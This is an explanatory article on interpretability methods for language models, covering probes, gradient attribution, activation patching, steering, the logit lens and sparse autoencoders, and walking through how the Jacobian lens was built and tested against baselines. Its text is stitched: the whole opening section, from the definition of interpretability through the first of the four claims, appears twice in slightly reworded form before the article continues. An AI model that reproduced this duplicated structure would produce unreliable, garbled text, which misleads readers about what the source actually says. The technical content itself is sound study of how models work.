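# Building a new interpretability technique and testing whether it shows more than probes and attributions

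## What probes, attributions and other tools can show

Interpretability is the study of what information a trained neural network's internal numbers carry and how those numbers lead to its output. Engineers choose how a network learns, but nobody writes down what it learns, and the result is billions of numerical weights without documentation. An interpretability technique turns some of the numbers that the network computes into a claim a person can read, for instance that a chatbot's internals carry the age of its user, or that one component responds to dates. Such claims are easy to produce but harder to check, and much confusion comes from treating evidence for one kind of claim as evidence for another.

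### Activations, layers and the residual stream

Most current work concerns transformers, the architecture behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns each one a vector, a list of numbers that often runs to thousands of entries. A stack of layers then changes these vectors step by step. The vector at one layer and one token position is an activation. Within each layer an attention module brings in information from other positions, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small network of its own, transforms each position separately. Neither overwrites the vector; each computes an update and adds it on. With $h_\ell$ for the activation after layer $\ell$, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write this as

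$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell),$$

leaving out a normalisation step that rescales the vectors. The running total is the residual stream. At any layer it equals the token's starting vector plus everything that the attention modules and MLPs have added so far. After the last layer the network multiplies the activation by an output matrix, which gives one score (a logit) for every token in its vocabulary, and a function named softmax turns the scores into probabilities for the next token.

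The architecture gives no special role to individual coordinates of the residual stream, so a concept need not correspond to any one of them. Many researchers assume that a concept corresponds to a direction, a fixed pattern across all the coordinates, and that an activation is roughly a weighted sum of such directions. A feature is whatever in the model corresponds to a concept in this way. Barez and colleagues call this assumption a useful approximation but cite counterexamples. The counterexamples matter because linear probes, steering and sparse autoencoders all rely on the assumption.

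### Six standard tools

A linear probe takes activations from many inputs, each with a label that the researcher supplies (is this statement true? is this word a noun?), and puts out a predicted label for activations it has not met before. For a yes-or-no property $z$ the prediction is

$$P(z = 1 \mid h) = \sigma(w \cdot h + c),$$

where $\sigma$ squashes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training adjusts only $w$ and $c$; the network under study stays fixed. The result is usually an accuracy on held-out examples. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, notes that this number depends on the form of the probe, on the labelled data and on the data that trained the original network, so it is never a reading of the network alone.

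Gradient attribution takes a single input and one output score $S$, and gives each input variable a number for its contribution. In the simplest version, gradient times input, variable $x_i$ gets

$$R_i = x_i \cdot \frac{\partial S}{\partial x_i}.$$

The gradient is the change in $S$ per unit of change in $x_i$, for very small changes. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) shows why multiplying it by $x_i$ matters, using a model of the capital that two investments will yield, $1.05x_1 + 10x_2$. The second investment yields far more per unit of money, but if somebody put 1,000 into the first and 50 into the second, the first would contribute 1,050 to the total and the second only 500.

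Gradients mislead where a function goes flat. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example of a function that climbs from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and stays at 1 from there on. At $x = 2$ the slope is zero, so $x$ gets no credit for an output that it alone produced. Their remedy, integrated gradients, averages the slope along the straight line from a neutral reference input $x'$ to the actual input:

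$$\mathrm{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial S\big(x' + t(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,dt.$$

In the example this gives 1, the correct value, and in general the scores add up to $S(x) - S(x')$. However, somebody has to choose the reference input, which for images is usually a black picture. For text, Bau Lab's *Week 7*, a course page on attribution, lists options including zero vectors, padding tokens and averages over the vocabulary, and warns that the choice can change the scores dramatically. Researchers also apply gradient times input to activations inside the network. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) points out that this use has a different name, attribution patching, because people working on language models rediscovered the method.

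Activation patching itself needs two inputs. The researcher runs the network on both, copies an activation $\tilde h$ from the second run into the first at a chosen layer and position, and lets the rest of the computation proceed. What comes out is the change in the output score:

$$\Delta = S\big(x \mid do(h := \tilde h)\big) - S(x).$$

The $do$ notation comes from causal inference, and *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) uses it for replacing an activation with its value from another input. For example, one can test which activation, copied from the prompt "The capital of Italy is" into "The capital of France is", changes the answer from Paris to Rome. If the replacement value is zero or an average instead, the intervention is an ablation.

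Steering takes a direction $\phi$ and a strength $\alpha$ and adds the one to the activation in proportion to the other while the network runs:

$$h \leftarrow h + \alpha\phi.$$

The output is ordinary text, and the researcher looks at how the behaviour has changed. In a well-known example, adding or removing a single direction makes chat models more or less likely to refuse requests. Barez and colleagues caution that success with one direction does not mean a model represents refusal only there, or that the direction captures the whole representation.

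The logit lens, which a pseudonymous researcher called nostalgebraist proposed in 2020, takes an activation from a middle layer and treats it as though it came from the last one:

$$\mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(h_\ell)\big),$$

where $W_U$ is the output matrix and "norm" the final rescaling. The result is a ranking of the vocabulary, so that a half-finished computation comes out as a list of words. This works to the extent that middle layers use the same coordinates as the last, and nothing in the architecture guarantees that they do. Later relatives include the tuned lens, which learns a separate translation for each layer, and the Jacobian lens.

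A sparse autoencoder (SAE) takes an activation and returns a short list of active latents, each with a strength $f_i$ and a direction $d_i$ from a large learned dictionary. The strengths are $f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_e h + c_e)$, where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and training makes this quantity small over many activations:

$$\Big\lVert h - c_d - \sum_i f_i d_i \Big\rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i.$$

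The first term rewards an accurate reconstruction, and the second rewards a sparse one. Training uses no labels. A person or a language model names each latent afterwards by reading the texts on which it is strongest and writing down what they seem to share.

### Four claims

Suppose a chat model declines a dangerous request, and a researcher finds a pattern in its activations that correlates with declining. The researcher might want to make four claims about it, each needing different evidence.

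One claim these tools can support is that refusal can be decoded from the activations. A probe with good held-out accuracy supports it directly. The logit lens does so for the special case of upcoming words, and an SAE latent does so if it is active on refusals and inactive elsewhere. In Joshi and colleagues' worked example, such correlations do not establish that the layer computes refusal, because an earlier layer might encode something else that affects both the activation and the answer. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) makes the same objection, that correlations are easy to find.

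The claim that a model uses information is stronger than the claim that the information can be decoded from it. Patching, ablation and steering test the stronger claim by changing something in the model, and gradients test it more indirectly by measuring sensitivity to change. Probes can decode information that doesn't help the model with its task. Belinkov describes an experiment in which he and two colleagues trained models on data where a linguistic property had the same value in every example, so it could not help with the task. Probes could still learn to predict the property from the models' representations. Interventions have limits too. On refusal, Joshi and colleagues allow the conclusion that intervening at a given point changes refusals under the conditions tested, but not that the researcher has found *the* mechanism of refusal, or that the effect will hold under a new kind of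 jailbreak. Steering gives the weakest evidence of these tools because a large enough change can give an activation a value it never takes on its own.

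## What probes, attributions and other tools can show

Interpretability is the study of what information a trained neural network's internal numbers carry and how those numbers lead to its output. Engineers choose how a network learns, but the result is billions of numerical weights with no record of what the network learned. An interpretability technique turns some of the numbers the network computes into a claim a person can read, for instance that a chatbot's internals encode its user's age, or that one component responds to dates. Such claims are easy to produce but harder to check, and much confusion comes from treating evidence for one kind of claim as evidence for another.

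### Activations, layers and the residual stream

Most current work concerns transformers, the architecture behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns each one a vector, a list of numbers that often runs to thousands of entries. A stack of layers then changes these vectors step by step. The vector at one layer and one token position is an activation. Within each layer an attention module brings in information from other positions, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small network of its own, transforms each position separately. Neither overwrites the vector; each computes an update and adds it on. With $h_\ell$ for the activation after layer $\ell$, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write this as

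$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell),$$

leaving out a normalisation step that rescales the vectors. The running total is the residual stream. At any layer it equals the token's starting vector plus everything that the attention modules and MLPs have added so far. After the last layer the network multiplies the activation by an output matrix, which gives one score (a logit) for every token in its vocabulary, and a function named softmax turns the scores into probabilities for the next token.

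The architecture gives the individual coordinates of the residual stream no special role, so a concept need not correspond to any one of them. Many researchers assume that a concept lies along a direction, a fixed pattern across all the coordinates, and that an activation is roughly a weighted sum of such directions. A feature is whatever in the model corresponds to a concept in this way. Barez and colleagues regard the assumption as a useful approximation and cite counterexamples. These counterexamples matter because linear probes, steering and sparse autoencoders all rely on the assumption.

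### Six standard tools

A linear probe takes activations from many inputs, each with a label that the researcher supplies (is this statement true? is this word a noun?), and puts out a predicted label for new activations. For a yes-or-no property $z$ the prediction is

$$P(z = 1 \mid h) = \sigma(w \cdot h + c),$$

where $\sigma$ squashes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training adjusts only $w$ and $c$; the network under study stays fixed. The result is usually an accuracy on held-out examples. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, notes that this number depends on the form of the probe, on the labelled data and on the data that trained the original network, so it is never a reading of the network alone.

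Gradient attribution takes a single input and one output score $S$, and gives each input variable a number for its contribution. In the simplest version, gradient times input, variable $x_i$ gets

$$R_i = x_i \cdot \frac{\partial S}{\partial x_i}.$$

The gradient is the change in $S$ per unit of change in $x_i$, for very small changes. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) shows why multiplying the gradient by $x_i$ matters, using a model of the capital that two investments will yield, $1.05x_1 + 10x_2$. The second investment yields far more per unit of money. But if somebody puts 1,000 into the first and 50 into the second, the first contributes 1,050 to the total and the second only 500.

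Gradients mislead where a function goes flat. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example of a function that climbs from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and stays at 1 from there on. At $x = 2$ the slope is zero, so $x$ gets no credit for an output that it alone produced. Their remedy, integrated gradients, averages the slope along the straight line from a neutral reference input $x'$ to the actual input:

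$$\mathrm{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial S\big(x' + t(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,dt.$$

In the example this gives 1, as it should, and in general the scores add up to $S(x) - S(x')$. However, somebody has to choose the reference input. For images, a black picture is a natural choice. For text, Bau Lab's *Week 7*, a course page on attribution, lists zero vectors, padding tokens and average embeddings among the options, and warns that the choice can change the scores dramatically. Researchers also apply gradient times input to activations inside the network. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) points out that they rediscovered the method there and called it attribution patching.

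Activation patching itself needs two inputs. The researcher runs the network on both, copies an activation $\tilde h$ from the second run into the first at a chosen layer and position, and lets the rest of the computation proceed. What comes out is the change in the output score:

$$\Delta = S\big(x \mid do(h := \tilde h)\big) - S(x).$$

*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) uses the $do$ notation from causal inference for this kind of replacement. For example, a researcher can copy individual activations from a run on "The capital of Italy is" into a run on "The capital of France is" to find which one changes the answer from Paris to Rome. Replacing an activation with zero or an average, instead of a value from another input, is called ablation.

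Steering takes a direction $\phi$ and a strength $\alpha$, and adds the scaled direction to the activation while the network runs:

$$h \leftarrow h + \alpha\phi.$$

The output is ordinary text, and the researcher looks at how the model's behaviour has changed. In a well-known example, a single direction can push a chat model towards or away from refusing requests. Barez and colleagues caution that a direction can do this without being the only way, or the complete way, the model represents refusal.

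The logit lens, which a pseudonymous researcher called nostalgebraist proposed in 2020, takes an activation from a middle layer and treats it as though it came from the last one:

$$\mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(h_\ell)\big),$$

where $W_U$ is the output matrix and "norm" the final rescaling. The result is a ranking of the vocabulary, so that a half-finished computation comes out as a list of words. This works to the extent that middle layers use the same coordinates as the last, and nothing in the architecture guarantees that they do. Later relatives include the tuned lens, which learns a separate translation for each layer, and the Jacobian lens.

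A sparse autoencoder (SAE) takes an activation and returns a short list of active latents, each with a strength $f_i$ and a direction $d_i$ from a large learned dictionary. The strengths are $f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_e h + c_e)$, where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and training makes this quantity small over many activations:

$$\Big\lVert h - c_d - \sum_i f_i d_i \Big\rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i.$$

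The squared term penalises a poor reconstruction, and the sum weighted by $\lambda$ penalises using many latents at once. Training uses no labels. Afterwards, a person or a language model names each latent by looking at the texts on which it is strongest and writing down what they seem to share.

### Four claims that need different evidence

Suppose a chat model declines a dangerous request, and a researcher finds a pattern in its activations that correlates with declining. The weakest claim the researcher could make is that refusal can be decoded from the activations. A probe with good held-out accuracy supports this claim directly, as does an SAE latent that is active on refusals and inactive elsewhere. The logit lens provides the same kind of support, but only for upcoming words. Joshi and colleagues use this example to argue that correlation does not establish that the layer computes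 refusal, since an earlier layer might encode something else that affects both the activation and the answer. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) also records the complaint that correlations are easy to find.

Saying that the model uses the information is a stronger claim than saying that a probe can decode it. Patching, ablation and steering test this claim by changing something inside the model, and gradients test it less directly by measuring sensitivity to change. Belinkov describes an experiment in which he and two colleagues trained models on data where a linguistic property had the same value in every example, so that it could not help with the task. Probes could still learn to predict the property from the models' representations. Interventions also have limits. According to Joshi and colleagues, a researcher can conclude that intervening at a particular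 point changes refusals under the conditions tested, but not that this is *the* mechanism of refusal, or that the effect will survive a new kind of jailbreak. Steering is weaker evidence than a careful patch, because a large enough push can produce activations that the model never produces on its own.

A third kind of claim is that a verbal label for part of a model is correct, such as "refusal of medical requests" for an SAE latent. In *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, Kadem and Zheng (2026) distinguish plausible explanations, which match what people expect, from faithful ones, which match what the model does. An explanation can be one without being the other. None of the six tools settles whether a label is correct. The usual check is whether the label predicts when the latent will be active on new text. Joshi and colleagues observe that passing this check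 shows that the label picks out the right contexts, but not what the latent does to the output. Scores of this kind can also be high on random structure.

Finally, the researcher may claim that this knowledge helps someone do a task, such as finding out why the model refuses harmless questions. Probes, attributions and similar tools can't test that claim. The evidence has to come from people, or automated investigators, who attempt the task with and without the technique. Such evidence is scarce. *Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods* (Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to classify 617 explainability papers from three large machine-learning conferences in 2023 and 2024. The model classified 77% as proposing a new method, 56% as claiming to test faithfulness and 11% as including a user study. These figures are rough, because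 the classifier agreed with the human check on 88% of a sample of only 25 answers. The same team surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners, of whom 44.1% did not know how to check the quality of an explanation. An equal share said that explanations had helped them significantly, which is a reason not to treat users' satisfaction as proof that explanations help.

These claims do not each depend on the one before. A probe that flags deceptive answers could work well as an alarm even if the model never uses the direction the probe reads. But there would then be no reason to expect the alarm to keep working once the data change.

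### A network with two values

One example is a network small enough to understand completely. Its activation is $h = (a, b)$, where $a$ and $b$ are independent and each is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability. Its output is $y = 2a$.

A probe with weights $(0, 1)$ reads $b$ perfectly, which is commonly taken to mean that the network "represents" $b$. But the gradient of $y$ is 2 for $a$ and 0 for $b$, so gradient times input attributes $2a$ to $a$ and nothing to $b$. Integrated gradients from the reference $(0, 0)$ gives the same answer. Both methods give $b$ zero because $y$ does not depend on it, and Sundararajan and colleagues made it an axiom that such a variable gets no attribution. Patching in a new value of $b$ from another input also leaves $y$ unchanged, whereas changing $a$ from $+1$ to $-1$ moves $y$ from 2 to $-2$. Steering along $(0, 1)$ has no effect on $y$ at any strength,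 so the network does not use $b$ to compute $y$, even though a probe can decode it perfectly.

An SAE is less helpful here, because training would give the one variable that drives the output no latent of its own. The four possible activations are the corners of a square. One dictionary has four latents along the axes, for $a$ up, $a$ down, $b$ up and $b$ down. With directions of length 1, two latents are active at a time and their strengths add up to 2. Another dictionary points its four latents at the corners, so only one is active at a time, with strength $\sqrt{2}$, about 1.41. Both dictionaries rebuild every activation exactly, but the corner dictionary has the lower sparsity penalty. Training would therefore favour its latents, which stand for combinations such as "$a$ up and $b$ down". Joshi and colleagues warn more generally that a dictionary can be sparse and accurate without being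 the only way to describe the activations.

Now suppose $a$ and $b$ agree 90% of the time in the same network, with each still split evenly between $+1$ and $-1$. The gradient for $b$ is still zero, and patching $b$ alone still has no effect. But guessing that $b$ equals $a$ is right 90% of the time, and since the output is $2a$, someone who sees only the output can make that guess. A probe for $b$ that scores 90% may therefore be detecting only $a$.

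The correlation also makes cruder interventions misleading. In a real network, nobody knows in advance which part of the vector is $b$, so a researcher might patch in the whole activation from an input with the opposite $b$. This flips the output in 82% of cases, because $a$ usually flips too. Or the researcher might build a steering direction in a common way, by subtracting the average activation where $b = -1$ from the average where $b = +1$. This gives $(1.6, 2)$, since $a$ averages $-0.8$ in the first group and 0.8 in the second. Adding $\alpha$ times this direction raises the output by $3.2\alpha$, which makes $b$ look like a cause even though the whole effect comes from changing $a$.

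### Insight beyond existing methods

The 90% case shows why a new technique needs more than a high score. A technique gives insight beyond existing methods if it supplies correct information that the best available baselines do not supply when given the same data and effort. A baseline is a simpler or established method for the same task. Beating a weak baseline is not enough, and neither is beating one that had no labelled examples or tuning when the new technique had a thousand examples and a month of tuning.

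For probes there is a standard way to put a number on this. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, train one probe on the baseline information $B$ together with the activation, and another on $B$ alone with zeros in place of the activation, then take the difference in performance:

$$\mathrm{Perf}([B; h]) - \mathrm{Perf}([B; 0]).$$

In the two-value network, with $a$ as the baseline, this is 100% minus 90%, or 10 points. The share that the activation adds depends on the unit. Chance is 50%, so in accuracy the activation adds 10 of the 50 points available above chance, or a fifth. In bits of information, $a$ supplies about 0.53 of the 1 bit needed to determine $b$, and the rest of the activation supplies 0.47, or nearly half.

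Training separate probes on the activation and the baseline, then subtracting their scores, can be badly misleading. Suppose the baseline is $a$, the property to predict is $b$, and a technique outputs $b$ when the two disagree and zero otherwise. Alone, the technique predicts $b$ 55% of the time, compared with 90% for $a$. Together with $a$, it predicts $b$ perfectly, so it contains the information the baseline lacked. Hewitt and colleagues found a real case of this in RoBERTa, a language model from 2019. When they subtracted scores, information about parts of speech seemed to decay in the later layers. When they conditioned on the word's identity instead, they found that the information added by context persisted much deeper, while the information already available from the word alone decayed.

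The correction can also go against published results. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, rechecked four well-known sets of probes on language models, asking how well simple features of the input text predict the same property (the floor) and what share of the remaining distance to the best possible score (the ceiling) each probe covers:

$$U = \frac{\text{probe score} - \text{floor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{floor}}.$$

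When probes read the coordinates of places around the world from Llama-2, fragments of the place names alone explained 61% of the variance, and the probes explained 63–77% of the rest, so the worldwide result holds up. For places within New York City, the text-only baseline was 0.33, while the published probe scores were 0.22 for the smaller model and 0.36 for the larger. Those scores are too close to the baseline or below it to show whether the probes read a map of the city or just borough names in the text. These comparisons come from a single independent researcher and mostly assume that a perfect score was possible, so the 63–77% range is approximate. The New York comparison does not depend on that assumption.

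A baseline also has to fit the claim. If a technique is supposed to show that a model uses $b$, the baseline to beat is patching. Outscoring a probe proves little in that case, because a probe doesn't test whether the model uses $b$.

### Artefacts of the method

An artefact is a result that comes from how the method works rather than from anything the network represents or does. A flexible probe can memorise its training labels, and its accuracy then reflects the probe rather than the network. The steering effect of $b$ in the correlated example is an artefact of building the direction from group averages. Integrated gradients can also produce artefacts. With the input $(1, -1)$ and the reference $(1, 1)$, it gives both variables in the two-value network a score of zero. These scores are correct for that reference, since the output is 2 in both cases, but they don't show that neither variable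 matters to the network.

Artefacts are hard to spot because the correct explanation of a large network's behaviour is usually unknown. Sundararajan and colleagues reported that no empirical test they could think of could distinguish faults in the model, faults in the attribution method and side effects of altering the data. They turned to axioms instead, but these only narrow the choice of method. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) notes that every proof singling out integrated gradients fixes the class of methods and the path in advance. A null control checks for artefacts more directly by running the technique where the structure it is meant to detect cannot exist.

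## Building and checking a prototype, with the Jacobian lens as the example

The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which researchers at Anthropic published in July 2026, is a good technique to follow from idea to outside replication because they reported the variants they tried as well as the one they kept, and several outsiders have since rebuilt the lens, with mixed results.

### The question, and what was wrong with the logit lens

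*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) examines which internal representations a model is ready to put into words if the occasion arises. Much of what a model computes is not ready to be verbalized in this way. For example, a model continuing a passage with fixed-width lines has to track the line length, but it is not about to mention the number.

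The logit lens, the obvious tool for the question, often produces a gibberish word list in earlier layers because their coordinates differ from the last layer's. It also treats every activation as a prediction of the next token. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, gives an example of why that matters in *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* (2026). In the sentence "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", a model retrieves facts about Jordan, including basketball and Chicago, at the token "Jordan", before later words determine which fact is needed. "Basketball" is very unlikely to be the next word at that point, though it becomes likely a little later.

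### The averaged Jacobian

A Jacobian is a table of gradients between two vectors. The entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is the change in coordinate $i$ of one vector per unit of change in coordinate $j$ of the other. Here the vector that changes is the activation $h_{\ell,t}$ at layer $\ell$ and position $t$, and the vector that responds is the last layer's activation at the same position or a later one, $t'$. Gurnee and colleagues average this table over many prompts and over all such pairs of positions:

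$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{\text{prompt},\,t,\,t'\ge t}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right].$$

They used 1,000 passages of 128 tokens each, from text resembling a model's training data. The result is one square matrix per layer, which carries an activation forward into the last layer's coordinates. The readout is the logit lens with this one extra step:

$$\mathrm{lens}(h_\ell) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big).$$

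If $J_\ell$ is the identity matrix, the Jacobian lens is the same as the logit lens. Each vocabulary token has its own direction at each layer, the matching row of $W_U J_\ell$, which a researcher can steer along or ablate.

The Jacobian lens averages over contexts because a Jacobian from a single prompt mixes what an activation generally disposes the model to say with how that prompt uses the activation. Suppose that a push along the "France" direction raises the score of "France" by 0.5 in every context, and raises the score of "Paris" by 4, but only in the one context in twenty that asks for a capital. In that context, a single Jacobian ranks "Paris" first. The average over all twenty contexts is 0.5 for "France" and 0.2 for "Paris", so the lens ranks the concept above the answer. The lens also averages over later positions, so it can pick up words, such as "basketball", that the model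 may say soon but not next.

The later layers are not linear, so the average Jacobian is only approximate for any single prompt. The lens is also limited to concepts that have a single token in the vocabulary. "Prompt injection", an attack hidden in text that a model reads, appears as "prompt" and "injection", and the reader has to put the two together.

### Steps of a prototype

The easiest way to start is with a small open model and a prompt that has an obvious but unstated middle step. *J-Space* (2026), a community article about the Jacobian lens (J-lens), used Gemma 3 4B, a Google model with 34 layers, and the prompt "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". The model has to identify the animal as a spider before it can answer "eight legs". With the logit lens, the middle layers gave fillers such as "been" and "not". "Spider" appeared only after layer 26, and "eight" at layer 29. With the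 J-lens, "spiders" appeared at layer 21 and ranked first from layer 22 to layer 24, before words such as "legs" and "claws" replaced it.

Every readout ranks a whole vocabulary at every layer and position, so a researcher who already knows that the answer involves a spider will probably find "spider" somewhere. Researchers should therefore write down the expected word, position and layers before running the lens, along with the result that would count as a failure. In their main comparison, Gurnee and colleagues fixed the word and a single position for each prompt in advance, but they counted a success at any layer. They also concede that they decided partly after the fact where to draw the line between the layers that hold intermediate steps and the final layers that prepare the output.

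The code then needs checking. *JLence*, an individual's code repository that rebuilds the lens for four models of 1.5 to 9 billion parameters, includes useful tests with known answers. Reading the last layer through the lens has to reproduce the model's own output scores. Replacing $J_\ell$ with the identity matrix has to reproduce the logit lens. At the last layer, an activation affects only its own position, so only $S$ of the $S(S+1)/2$ pairs of positions in a passage of $S$ tokens contribute. The averaged matrix must therefore have $2/(S+1)$ on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. All three results matched exactly on every model.

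A further check uses finite differences. It pushes the activation a small distance $\varepsilon$ along some direction $v$, runs the rest of the network $F$, does the same in the opposite direction, and compares the result with what the Jacobian predicts:

$$J v \approx \frac{F(h + \varepsilon v) - F(h - \varepsilon v)}{2\varepsilon}.$$

In *JLence*, the two sides agreed to within 0.5–2.1%, but only with the right step size. A smaller step is better in exact arithmetic, but computers round, and subtracting two large, nearly equal numbers can leave mostly rounding error. On the largest of the four models, Gemma-2-9b, the disagreement was 0.5% at a step of 0.1, 7% at 0.01 and 33% at 0.001. Someone who tried only the smallest step would have mistaken the rounding error for a bug.

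Such checks show that the code computes the formula, but not that the formula finds anything. In a later test on GPT-2, the code passed a finite-difference check to within one part in a million, yet the J-lens still did worse than the logit lens at almost every layer.

Next comes a record of every variant. Gurnee and colleagues list theirs:

- The gradient can run to the last layer or stop one short of it. Their default for Claude Sonnet 4.5 stops one short, although the formula in their main text runs to the end, which anyone rebuilding the lens needs to know.
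- The gradient can include or leave out the effect of an activation on where later attention modules look.
- The average can cover the current position, later positions or both.
- The average can be a mean or a median, with or without outlying positions and prompts.
- The text can vary in kind and in amount, from 1 passage to 1,000.

They scored five recipes, each with a mean and with a median, for ten variants in total. Readers need to know how many variants were tried because each one is another chance to get a high score by luck.

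### Which design choice does the work

Changing one choice at a time shows where the gain comes from. Gurnee and colleagues describe the results as fairly consistent across their recipes, though a mean that stops one layer short is slightly better at finding hidden words. Nanda notes that, in the same results, versions of the lens that use only a single position do only mildly better than the logit lens, so he credits the rest of the gain to later positions.

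His reading fits the basketball example but is hard to reconcile with the original diagnosis. A J-lens restricted to the current position still corrects for the change of coordinates between layers, so if it barely beats the logit lens, the correction alone helps little. However, the scoring may understate the benefit, because it accepts the hidden word at any layer, and a hidden word often stays readable until the late layers, where the logit lens works well. According to Nanda, the lens's developers report that even the single-position version looks better than the logit lens in earlier layers. They judged this by eye, and a score that rewarded finding the word early would test it.

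The amount of text matters surprisingly little. The J-lens beat both competing methods with as few as 10 passages, and Nanda calls the result with one passage respectable. Using one passage means there is no averaging over prompts, which suggests that a wide range of contexts contributes less than the France example implies. Still, even a single passage of 128 tokens provides 8,256 pairs of positions to average over.

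Prototyping takes little compute. Each passage requires one backward pass (a run of the procedure that computes gradients) for each coordinate of an activation. Nanda's team fitted a lens to Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, a very large open model, with four prompts in about an hour on eight H200 chips.

### Against the logit lens and the tuned lens

The tuned lens gets its translation for each layer by training. It fits a matrix $A_\ell$ and a fixed vector $b_\ell$ so that

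$$\mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell)\big)$$

comes as close as possible to the model's final prediction. This makes it good at guessing the output early and bad at showing the steps on the way. On one prompt with the answer "red" and the unspoken middle step Mars, the J-lens gave "color", then "Mars", then "red" as it moved up the layers. The tuned lens gave "red" from a point 38% of the way through the network onwards. Nanda's explanation is that a fitted map picks up whatever tends to be present at the last layer when a concept is present now, including conclusions that later layers have yet to compute. A derivative measures only what a tiny push would change, and a tiny push is too small to set off that further computation.

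Gurnee and colleagues assembled six sets of prompts to compare the three lenses. Each prompt required a known intermediate word that appeared in neither the input nor the expected output. The sets covered facts that take two steps to recall, associations, questions in other languages, arithmetic involving the order of operations, rhyming poetry, and misspelled words. For each lens, they measured the share of intermediate words that ranked in the top $k$ of its list, for many values of $k$. They combined these shares into one score, which would be 1 for a lens that always ranked the intermediate word first.

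The J-lens performed best on all six sets, beating the logit lens modestly on two-step facts and associations and substantially on the other four. The tuned lens performed worst overall and found almost nothing on associations and poetry. In those two sets, the readout position comes just before a full stop or a line break, so a lens that anticipates the next token reveals little there.

On two-step facts, ablating the J-lens direction for a hidden word changed the output about twice as much as ablating the corresponding direction from either of the other lenses. But the J-lens agreed least with the model's own next-token predictions, trailing even the uncorrected logit lens through most of the network, while the tuned lens agreed most. Gurnee and colleagues regard this as desirable because they did not build the lens to anticipate the output.

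That defence is fair if the claim stays equally narrow. The team wrote the six tests around the question the J-lens was meant to answer. The results support the claim that it exposes unspoken steps on Claude better than the two most similar methods do, but they don't show that it is a better lens for every purpose.

The same team built another variant, the "template lens", to get directions for words of several tokens. Claude wrote passages that lead up to each of about 12,700 common words. For each word, the team averaged the activations just before it, subtracted the average for all the other words and corrected for how activations vary in general. On prompts with hidden words such as "photosynthesis", the template lens still performed well, while the J-lens did much worse. But the trade-off between the two designs is hard to escape. Like the tuned lens, the template lens is fitted to predict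 what comes next, and in early layers it sometimes jumps to the answer.

### Swapping a spider for an ant

A lens that lists "spider" might be reading a by-product that the model never uses. To test this, Gurnee and colleagues took the lens directions for "spider" and "ant", measured how much of each an activation contained, and exchanged the two amounts:

$$h \leftarrow h + V\big(\sigma(c) - c\big), \qquad c = V^{+}h.$$

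The columns of $V$ are the two directions, $\sigma$ exchanges the two entries of $c$, and $V^{+}$ is the pseudoinverse of $V$, which recovers the amount of each direction even when the two overlap. The swap turns an activation with 3 units of spider and 0.5 of ant into one with 0.5 of spider and 3 of ant, and changes nothing outside those two directions. On the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered 8 before the swap and 6 after.

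The swap was tested on 50 such two-step prompts, with replacements picked at random from the same category. It made the matching new answer the model's top answer in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and in 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. It also worked on a planned rhyme. Claude originally ended a couplet with "the coming fight", and swapping "fight" for "light" changed the ending to "morning light", so the planned last word had influenced the word before it.

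A related experiment tested whether Claude uses the same direction to answer many kinds of question. Swapping France for China changed its answers about the capital, the language and the continent together. But across sixteen kinds of question about countries, months, animals and number words, swaps succeeded in only 76 of 192 trials at ordinary strength and 101 at double strength. At ordinary strength, they worked in 42 of 48 trials on countries and in none of 48 on number words. Most failures came where the activation contained little of the original direction before the swap. Claude may handle small numbers somewhere the lens doesn't reach, or represent them along directions that don't line up with the number tokens. These experiments don't show which explanation is right.

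The successes could have several other explanations. One is that the "spider" direction contains a bit of "8" and the "ant" direction a bit of "6", so that swapping the animals also swaps the answers. If so, swapping the answers directly should take effect at the same depth as swapping the animals. Gurnee and colleagues found that the animal swap takes effect earlier, by a median of about 17%, which suggests that the model uses the intermediate concept before it has computed the answer.

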